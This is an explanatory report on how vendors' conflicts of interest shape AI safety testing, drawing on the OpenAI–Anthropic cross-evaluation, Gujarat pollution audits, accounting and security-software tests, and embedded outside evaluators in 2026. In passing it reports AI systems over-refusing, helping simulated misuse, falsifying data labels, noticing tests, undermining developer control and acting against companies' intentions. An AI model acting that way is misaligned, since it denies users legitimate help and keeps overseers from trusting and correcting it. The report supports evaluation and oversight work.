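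AI judges can interpret even a neutral-sounding standard differently. When Anthropic measured political even-handedness, it checked its Claude judge against GPT-5 on 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Neither judge's interpretation of even-handedness is obviously wrong. A panel of judges from several companies averages their policies, but a hospital or school may want something different from all of them.

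### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results:

- Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores in one test of whether a model would reveal a secret password.
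- The Claude models slightly outperformed o3 when a user tried to make them break their standing instructions.
- They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.
- In a test of factual accuracy they declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more answers.

The jailbreak test shows how an automated judge can score a rival's models unfairly even when no one intends it. OpenAI used 60 questions from areas that its own policies prohibit, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an automated judge scored the replies. OpenAI's researchers read the replies and concluded that judge errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's two reasoning models. The judge misgraded some replies that redirected the user instead of refusing outright. In one case, a prejudiced landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled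 people without breaking the law. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that apply equally to all tenants, and the judge marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

Whether some of the remaining responses count as failures depends on policy. When asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, both Claude models described segregation laws, propaganda and housing discrimination, while o3 and o4-mini resisted. OpenAI classed the Claude replies as failures, though a history teacher might well consider them acceptable.

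Another feature of OpenAI's tests favoured Claude. Human testers had developed the attacks in the standing-instructions test against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the same messages to Claude. The attacks therefore targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models and could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

For its half of the exercise, Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations, along with hand-built scenarios and 50 longer investigations of each model. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons, much more readily than Claude did. But o3 also refused too much, in about 4% of extreme cases, compared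 with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. It also ran most tests through text-based software that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic still ranked OpenAI's o3 above its own Claude Opus 4, so any bias towards Claude was too weak to reverse the ranking, though it could have narrowed o3's lead.

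A competitor has little reason to go easy on a rival's product, and it brings tests the rival hasn't thought of. OpenAI said it found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable, including those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". But a competitor gains when its rival looks unsafe. It also knows less about how to run the rival's models properly, and it brings a judge that reflects its own policies. Companies that agree to publish about each other might also be more polite. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from its comparison, and that warning is fair given how much the judge's errors affected the results.

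The two companies don't appear to have repeated the exchange. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, so this kind of testing can continue only while the rival permits it. Anthropic has continued to test competitors by itself, and in summer 2026 it ran simulations of harmful agent behaviour on its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Anthropic, 2026).

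### The comparison nobody seems to have published

The exchange couldn't isolate judge bias, because each company changed the scenarios, the software and the judge at once. A direct test would take one set of replies from the vendor's models and its rivals', have people label the harmful ones, and compare how many the vendor's judge missed in each group. No published study seems to do this for Petri, Promptfoo or Microsoft's red-teaming agent.

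Anthropic's January 2026 audit used judges from three companies on identical transcripts, but the post about it gives only the averages of their scores. If Anthropic published each judge's scores, anyone could check whether Claude Opus 4.5 scored Claude models lower than the Gemini and GPT judges did, after allowing for how strict each judge is in general. That comparison wouldn't reveal blind spots that all three judges share, so people would still need to read the transcripts to find those.

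## Evidence from other industries: factory audits, accounting and security software

No one seems to have directly tested AI vendors' judges for bias, but economists have tested pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They compared the auditors' reports on factories with measurements a second team took there soon afterwards. They also changed the auditors' working conditions at about half the factories, chosen at random, to see whether the reports became more honest. Accounting and computer security have had similar conflicts of interest, but the evidence from both is weaker.

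### Factories that chose their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court created India's first system of outside environmental audits in 1996, because government inspections didn't seem to be keeping factories within pollution limits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an approved audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, took samples of air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

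The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the factory still chose and paid its auditor, so a firm with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the required samples. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and some people in the business told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator barely looked at the reports because it assumed they were inaccurate.

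### Four changes at once

The researchers and the regulator ran the experiment with 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and put 233 under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the cost of a typical audit and a small profit.
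- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated the following for each pollutant and averaged the results:

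error = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of recheck readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, the measure penalised auditors who consistently reported too little pollution more than those who were merely careless.

### What happened to the reports

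Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table's first two rows count readings of particulate matter (soot and dust) between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The last row covers all the pollutants.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
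| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as legal | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, but the rechecks found that 59% of the factories exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some auditors still adjusted their figures.

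The rechecks didn't find the audits' cluster of readings just below the limit, as they should have if factories had simply cleaned up only as much as the law required. Factories also knew the audit dates in advance and could have switched on their filters for the day, which might explain part of the gap between the audits and the unannounced rechecks. But it can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new rules, because those factories knew the dates too.

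In Gujarat in 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the factories under the new rules. Their reports changed with their incentives, so the new rules did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. This is probably the most important result for AI testing, because it suggests that a vendor's incentives can affect test results even when its testers are skilled and honest.

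### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research centre with which the economists are affiliated, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

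The size of the effect also depends on a few heavily polluting factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were real, since those factories had a history of violations. Even so, the new rules hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limit, which was 57% under the old system and about 60% under the new one.

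The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but usually did so when readings were more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to fear from honest reports, and they made almost all the reductions. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly by reducing the harm from pollution.

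### Why nobody knows which change mattered most

Every factory under the new rules got all of the changes, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. If false reports fell by 80%, the cause could have been the random assignment, the pay, the rechecks or some combination.

The researchers also expected the parts to depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency would be valuable even with occasional rechecks. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for sampling. Without rechecks, auditors could accept the higher fee, skip the work and take a bribe as well.

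A few results give clues about the separate effects of the new rules. Reported pollution at the factories under these rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. But the researchers changed pay for all the auditors under the new rules at once, so something else that happened then could have contributed. They also found tentative evidence that a recent recheck made an audit firm more accurate at factories under the old system, though not at those under the new rules. The firm had probably realised that audits under the old system could now be rechecked too.

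So assigning AI evaluators at random, without rechecking their work or changing who pays them, would not necessarily produce the 80% improvement seen in Gujarat.

### From an experiment to a state programme

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with factories, and each factory pays a fixed price. J-PAL's account of the state programme doesn't describe rechecks or bonuses for accuracy.

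Seven years later, India's national auditor found flaws in Gujarat's environmental audits. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in the state, reviewed 26 audits of power stations, refineries and other industrial sites. It found mismatches between the environmental auditors' air readings and those from government inspections and automatic monitors. Only six of the 26 audits calculated a site's total emissions, and five of those got the figure wrong. The regulator hadn't asked the auditors for the missing data, and it kept the audits from the public.

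This doesn't show that random assignment failed. The national auditor made no comparison with audits from before 2015, and it looked mainly at heavy industry, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized factories. Some mismatches may also come from measuring on different days. But the review does show that an audit achieves little if the regulator doesn't use it. The state had abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018, which probably made that harder.

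India extended part of the idea to the whole country in August 2025. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now requires auditors to be assigned at random and bars them from checking their own firm's work. But it left the rules on fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the new rules don't address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

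### Where the comparison with AI testing breaks down

Built-in AI testing resembles Gujarat's old system because a party with a stake in the result chooses the tester. The AI case is worse in one respect, because OpenAI owns both Promptfoo and the GPT models that customers test with it, whereas Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories for work but didn't own them.

The biggest difference is that pollution has a physical measure. Two laboratories that sample the same pipe with the same method should get roughly the same figure, and the law sets a limit in milligrams. AI testing has no agreed measure of harm. Wan and colleagues found that the attack success rate for the same replies can vary widely depending on the judge. If a recheck of an AI test produced a different score, the vendor could reasonably answer that the second judge used a different definition of harm.

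Some AI failures are almost as easy to measure as pollution. For example, a tester can check whether an agent reveals a planted account number or whether a program passes a hidden test. These results would be good ones to recheck first, because an error is hard to dispute.

Text is also easier to recheck than waste water in one way. Pollution changes from day to day, but a second judge can score exactly the same replies as the first if the tool keeps them. Microsoft's cloud scans remove the attacks from the results, which makes rechecking much harder.

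The Gujarat factories cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down. Most AI test reports go only to the customer, who may be in a hurry to launch. More accurate tests would still help customers who want to know about problems, but the Gujarat evidence gives little reason to expect that they would change the behaviour of other customers.

### Accounting: auditors that also sell advice

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after misleading investors about its finances. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. Many people concluded that Andersen had been too lenient because it wanted to keep the consulting income. That is plausible, but one case can't prove it, especially since the audit fee alone gave Andersen a reason to be lenient.

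Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the public companies they audit. The Act also created an oversight body that can investigate and fine auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, supported also requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but that rule wasn't adopted.

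The Act limited auditors' income from other services, but companies still pay their own auditors, which is the kind of arrangement that Gujarat's experiment replaced. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

Research on whether consulting makes audits worse has produced mixed results. The University of Notre Dame's *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* describes some evidence that it does. Researchers examined 29,502 observations from 2005 to 2015 and counted how often companies had to correct their published accounts, which means the auditor had missed an error. They concluded that audit offices that focused too heavily on consulting did worse audits, even for clients who bought no consulting from them.

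That last detail points to a cause other than favouritism. An office that earns most of its money from consulting may give its audits less attention. If so, a ban on selling both services to the same client wouldn't solve the problem. Similarly, a security company that makes most of its money from guardrails might neglect its testing tool, even for customers who never buy a guardrail.

*A meta‐analysis of the determinants of modified audit opinion decisions*, which combines 73 studies published between 1982 and 2011, also offers some support for the critics. A modified opinion is an auditor's formal warning about a company's accounts. Auditors who earned more from other services gave fewer of these warnings, but the link was statistically significant only in studies from outside the United States. Even there, the auditors may not have been lenient, since companies that can afford a lot of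 advice may be in better financial health.

However, high consulting fees paid to auditors aren't reliably linked to manipulated profits, and the research as a whole doesn't clearly show that they lower audit quality. An auditor who also advises a company may understand its business better and notice more errors. There is stronger evidence that investors trust such audits less, which would be a reason for an AI vendor to separate testing from sales even if its tests were fair.

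The question remains open partly because companies choose how much consulting to buy, and nobody has assigned consulting contracts at random, as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors. Most bad audits also go unnoticed unless an error comes to light.

Credit ratings offer slightly cleaner comparisons. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, compared two teams within a single agency and found that the internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more commercially minded ratings team. An AI company might get a similar benefit from a testing team that doesn't answer to the people selling the model, although both groups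 would still work for the same company.

A vendor that sells both a test and a guardrail is in much the same position as an auditor with a consulting business. But a platform vendor also has an interest in its own models, whereas Andersen didn't own Enron. A rule like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley would stop the vendor from selling guardrails to the customers it tests, but it wouldn't remove that interest. Accounting also has a public record of some of its failures, because companies have to announce corrections to their accounts. AI has no similar record of systems that passed a vendor's test and later caused harm, so researchers couldn't repeat the Notre Dame study for AI.

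### Security software: three vendors leave the test

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs cybersecurity programmes for the US government, has tested commercial security products since 2019. Each year it imitates real hackers' methods in a test environment and records which steps each product detects. These tests are closer to AI red teaming than financial audits are, and some of the same companies take part.

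Participation in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations is voluntary. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would skip that year's round. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that this would let the company focus on an internal security initiative and new products. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, withdrew in September. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritize its product and engineering work. Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason and added that its product had achieved 100% detection in the two previous rounds.

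The test takes a lot of staff time, so these explanations are believable, if incomplete. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted this reason but also blamed MITRE. He said that it tries to make the test harder every year and sometimes gets the balance wrong. It had also let its annual meetings with vendors lapse.

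Critics thought the test had become a marketing exercise. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called it "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on good publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike competes with all three companies that left, but it was taking part in the 2025 round, so Gofman had little commercial reason to belittle the test. Microsoft had used its results in advertising as recently as December 2024.

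The scores support the critics to some extent. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) gives figures for four rounds:

| Year | Vendors taking part | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Below 50% for two-thirds of vendors |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

MITRE imitates different hackers each year, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, products can't have improved that much in one year. A change in who takes part can also raise the average. If ten products detect 95% of attacks and ten detect 45%, the average is 70%. If the weaker ten stay away the next year, the average rises to 95% without any product improving. Weaker products staying away can't be the full explanation here, because Palo Alto Networks had reported perfect scores before it left.

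Vendors had also learned how to do well on MITRE's test. MITRE announces in advance which threats it will imitate and lets vendors adjust their products during the test. In 2024 it added harmless activity to make the test more realistic, and some vendors responded with settings that raised an alarm about almost everything. This improved their detection but would have given a real security team more false alarms than it could handle.

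MITRE doesn't rank the vendors, so each company can choose the figure it likes best. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also claimed 100% by counting detections differently. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned in SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% has probably left out some results, used unrealistic settings or treated the test as a contest.

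Another, less flattering explanation for the withdrawals is that a company that has advertised a perfect score gains little by returning for a harder test, because it can only match that score or do worse. There is no direct evidence that any of the three companies reasoned this way, and their public statements would probably have been the same whether or not they did.

### The 2026 round

MITRE (2025) promised closer cooperation with vendors in 2026, along with more transparency and consistency. Cooperation should bring some companies back and may fix flaws in the test. It also gives vendors more influence over a test they already know a lot about.

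At least one smaller company, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it would take part in MITRE's 2026 evaluations. But in September, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British tester SE Labs, while MITRE's evaluations faced changes. CrowdStrike and Sophos had reported 100% detection in MITRE's 2025 round. MITRE doesn't appear to have published any 2026 results by early December.

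The move to PIVOT suggests that these companies don't object to outside testing in general. Palo Alto Networks left one outside test and joined another within about a year. It may have found a better test, or it may have done what Gujarat's factories did and chosen an examiner that suited it. Researchers could tell by checking how often products do badly in PIVOT and whether SE Labs publishes those results.

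AI companies can also avoid tests they don't like, choose the most flattering way of counting successes, and prepare for attacks they know about. Customers should be especially wary of a public AI safety test on which every participant scores close to 100%.

MITRE has an advantage over AI testers. It carries out the simulated attacks itself, so it knows every step and can check whether a product detected each one. An AI red team also knows what it sent, but it still has to decide whether the reply was harmful.

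### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

A vendor that can't avoid a test may try to block publication of the results. In early 2017, CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs, a commercial testing firm in Texas, from publishing a comparison of security products that included CrowdStrike's Falcon. CrowdStrike lost (The Register, *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab*, 2017), and NSS Labs published the report, which gave Falcon a poor grade.

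CrowdStrike said that NSS Labs had tested Falcon through a reseller's account without permission. It told SecurityWeek that it had suspended the account as soon as it found out, that any results were incomplete and seriously flawed, and that NSS Labs was a "pay-for-play, for-profit business". If the suspension interrupted the test, CrowdStrike was partly responsible for the gaps it complained about. Anup Ghosh, who ran a competing firm, Invincea, whose product had just done well in the same test, argued that vendors should cooperate with several reputable testers instead of withdrawing.

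In 2018 NSS Labs filed its own lawsuit. It accused CrowdStrike, two other security companies and an industry body that sets testing standards of conspiring to avoid independent tests. Neither side won a clear victory:

- In May 2019 NSS Labs withdrew its Falcon results as part of a confidential settlement, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). It admitted that they were incomplete and apologised.
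- In August a judge dismissed its conspiracy claims, partly because it hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. TechTarget reported that the judge allowed NSS Labs to revise its complaint.
- In December NSS Labs (2019) dropped the case instead, in a way that left it free to sue again. It said that when it sued, it had found evidence that led it to suspect a conspiracy.

CrowdStrike's complaint about the test was at least partly right, so the tester's independence didn't guarantee an accurate result. But because the settlement is confidential, outsiders can't tell how much of the retraction was due to errors in the test and how much to the cost of fighting a larger company in court. Other testers may well have concluded that publishing a bad grade for a wealthy vendor is expensive, even if they are confident in the grade.

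CrowdStrike could cut off NSS Labs' access to Falcon because the software relies on CrowdStrike's own cloud. Companies that host AI models have the same power, and Anthropic used it when it withdrew OpenAI's special access to Claude. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open models, which they can run on their own computers.

An AI company would also have more room to dispute a bad result. CrowdStrike could argue about how NSS Labs ran its test, but everyone agreed that a security product should stop malicious software. An AI company could accept the test method and still insist that the replies weren't harmful. Evaluators who work inside an AI laboratory depend even more on its goodwill, because the laboratory decides what they can see.

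## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: how independent they are

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving six people from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that examines models' internal workings. OpenAI calls these evaluators embedded assessors. The arrangements at both companies are closer to independent verification than a vendor testing itself, but the companies still choose the evaluators and control much of what they can see and publish.

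### Why the evaluators wanted to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses the damage a model can do while the company's own staff use it, long before the public does. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by sending questions to a model. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it.

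Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41% to 51% of samples its output also mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model either way. Records of how Astra behaved during real work inside OpenAI would have been more useful.

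OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its older contracts with evaluators, which gave the company a lot of control over publication. Evaluators had to submit their work for written approval before publishing, and anything they learned from an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI described its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy.

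In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other companies to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September.

### What each company agreed to

METR's team has Anthropic hardware, a workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

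OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether they try to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring systems.
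- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
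| Who pays | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| What it can see | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Selected models, records and documents, and for some assessors selected staff |
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic's pledge describes a broad role: safety practices, incidents and alignment | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
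| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Can it publish against the company's wishes? | Yes for conclusions, not always for the evidence | Partly; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| How the deal ends | Anthropic promised ongoing access | Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months |

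Two of OpenAI's assessors have said that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo has said the pilot doesn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

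OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work. It told NPR in a statement that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report republished by MPR News. Transluce already has an agreement in principle for a broader assessment in early 2027. Altman didn't promise a small start, though starting small is reasonable when outsiders are about to handle some of the company's most valuable secrets.

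METR may learn more from the full records of one large training run than from a quick look at ten, but its independence depends on who picks the run. If OpenAI picks it, a good result is weak evidence about the other runs, just as a good result on a vendor's default attack set is weak evidence about the attacks left out. Two months before it signed the agreements, OpenAI had also published a list of four areas it wanted assessors to examine, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

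OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce negotiated a useful protection against undisclosed refusals. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### Talking to employees

Evaluators need to talk to employees because documents contain only what a company chose to write down. In the NPR report on MPR News, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees "tell you what you're missing", and that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to speak to them. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another.

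OpenAI approves in advance which of its employees Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Rules like this are sensible because one engineer's recollection may be wrong, and a published mistake would be hard to correct. But they also give OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo can partly offset this by reporting that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explaining how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

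OpenAI has also dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR. OpenAI itself gives METR confidential material, so a dispute like this is about who may decide to share it. Without knowing what the researchers shared and how, outsiders can't judge whether the company was enforcing ordinary confidentiality rules or punishing people for helping an evaluator. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they volunteer to evaluators.

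### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

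METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely publish the conclusions themselves and had the right to disclose the redactions. It listed which important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

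Anthropic's reason is believable, since rivals would want a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace. Like a Microsoft customer whose cloud scan hides the attacks, the public still can't see the missing material, but here an outside party, METR, has seen it. That is a real improvement, but only for readers who trust METR's judgment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

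Outside evaluations can be published with less redaction than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against those companies' intentions. METR said that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. The questions were different, though, and it may be possible to discuss an agent's misbehavior without revealing how to train a better agent.

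The autumn assessment is also an imperfect test of the October terms. METR began it two months before Anthropic announced staff-like access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Transluce faces a different restriction at OpenAI. It can examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish any results about such models. The public report will have to leave out any behaviour Transluce finds in them, however worrying. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version and can act on it, but the committee is part of the same organisation.

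### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though Anthropic did give it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR is a nonprofit that raises donations, so it doesn't need to report a favourable result to earn its next fee. Transluce, also a nonprofit, works with OpenAI on similar terms.

OpenAI's standard terms are different. In 2025 it said that it offered all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, that some declined it, and that payment never depended on the results. That rules out direct payment for favorable findings. But the auditors in Gujarat had a reason to be lenient even without a bonus for each clean report, because a reputation for leniency could bring them more work. An evaluator that depends on fees from a handful of AI companies has a similar reason to stay on good terms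 with them.

The commercial evaluators have more at stake. Accenture sells consulting to large companies, and Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Goodfire plans to use its own platform in its work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it believed it could be worth more on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI, but a company that OpenAI might one day own is an odd choice for an independent evaluator. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but customers should think of it more as help for OpenAI's engineers than as an audit.

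Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. That is a good rule, and OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Neither addresses evaluators' need for access as well as money. If METR stopped being an evaluator at Anthropic, it would lose no fee, but it would lose access, which is much of what makes its work there valuable.

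In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent even without payment. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many people with such ties. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

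The most serious problem is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which more staff wouldn't change. Social ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, and METR at least disclosed them. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is only about half a year of one person's work, but Anthropic has since given access to six. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work alongside a bank's employees. Unlike a bank, though, an AI company can send these outsiders away unless a law prevents it.

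### Findings the companies probably didn't want

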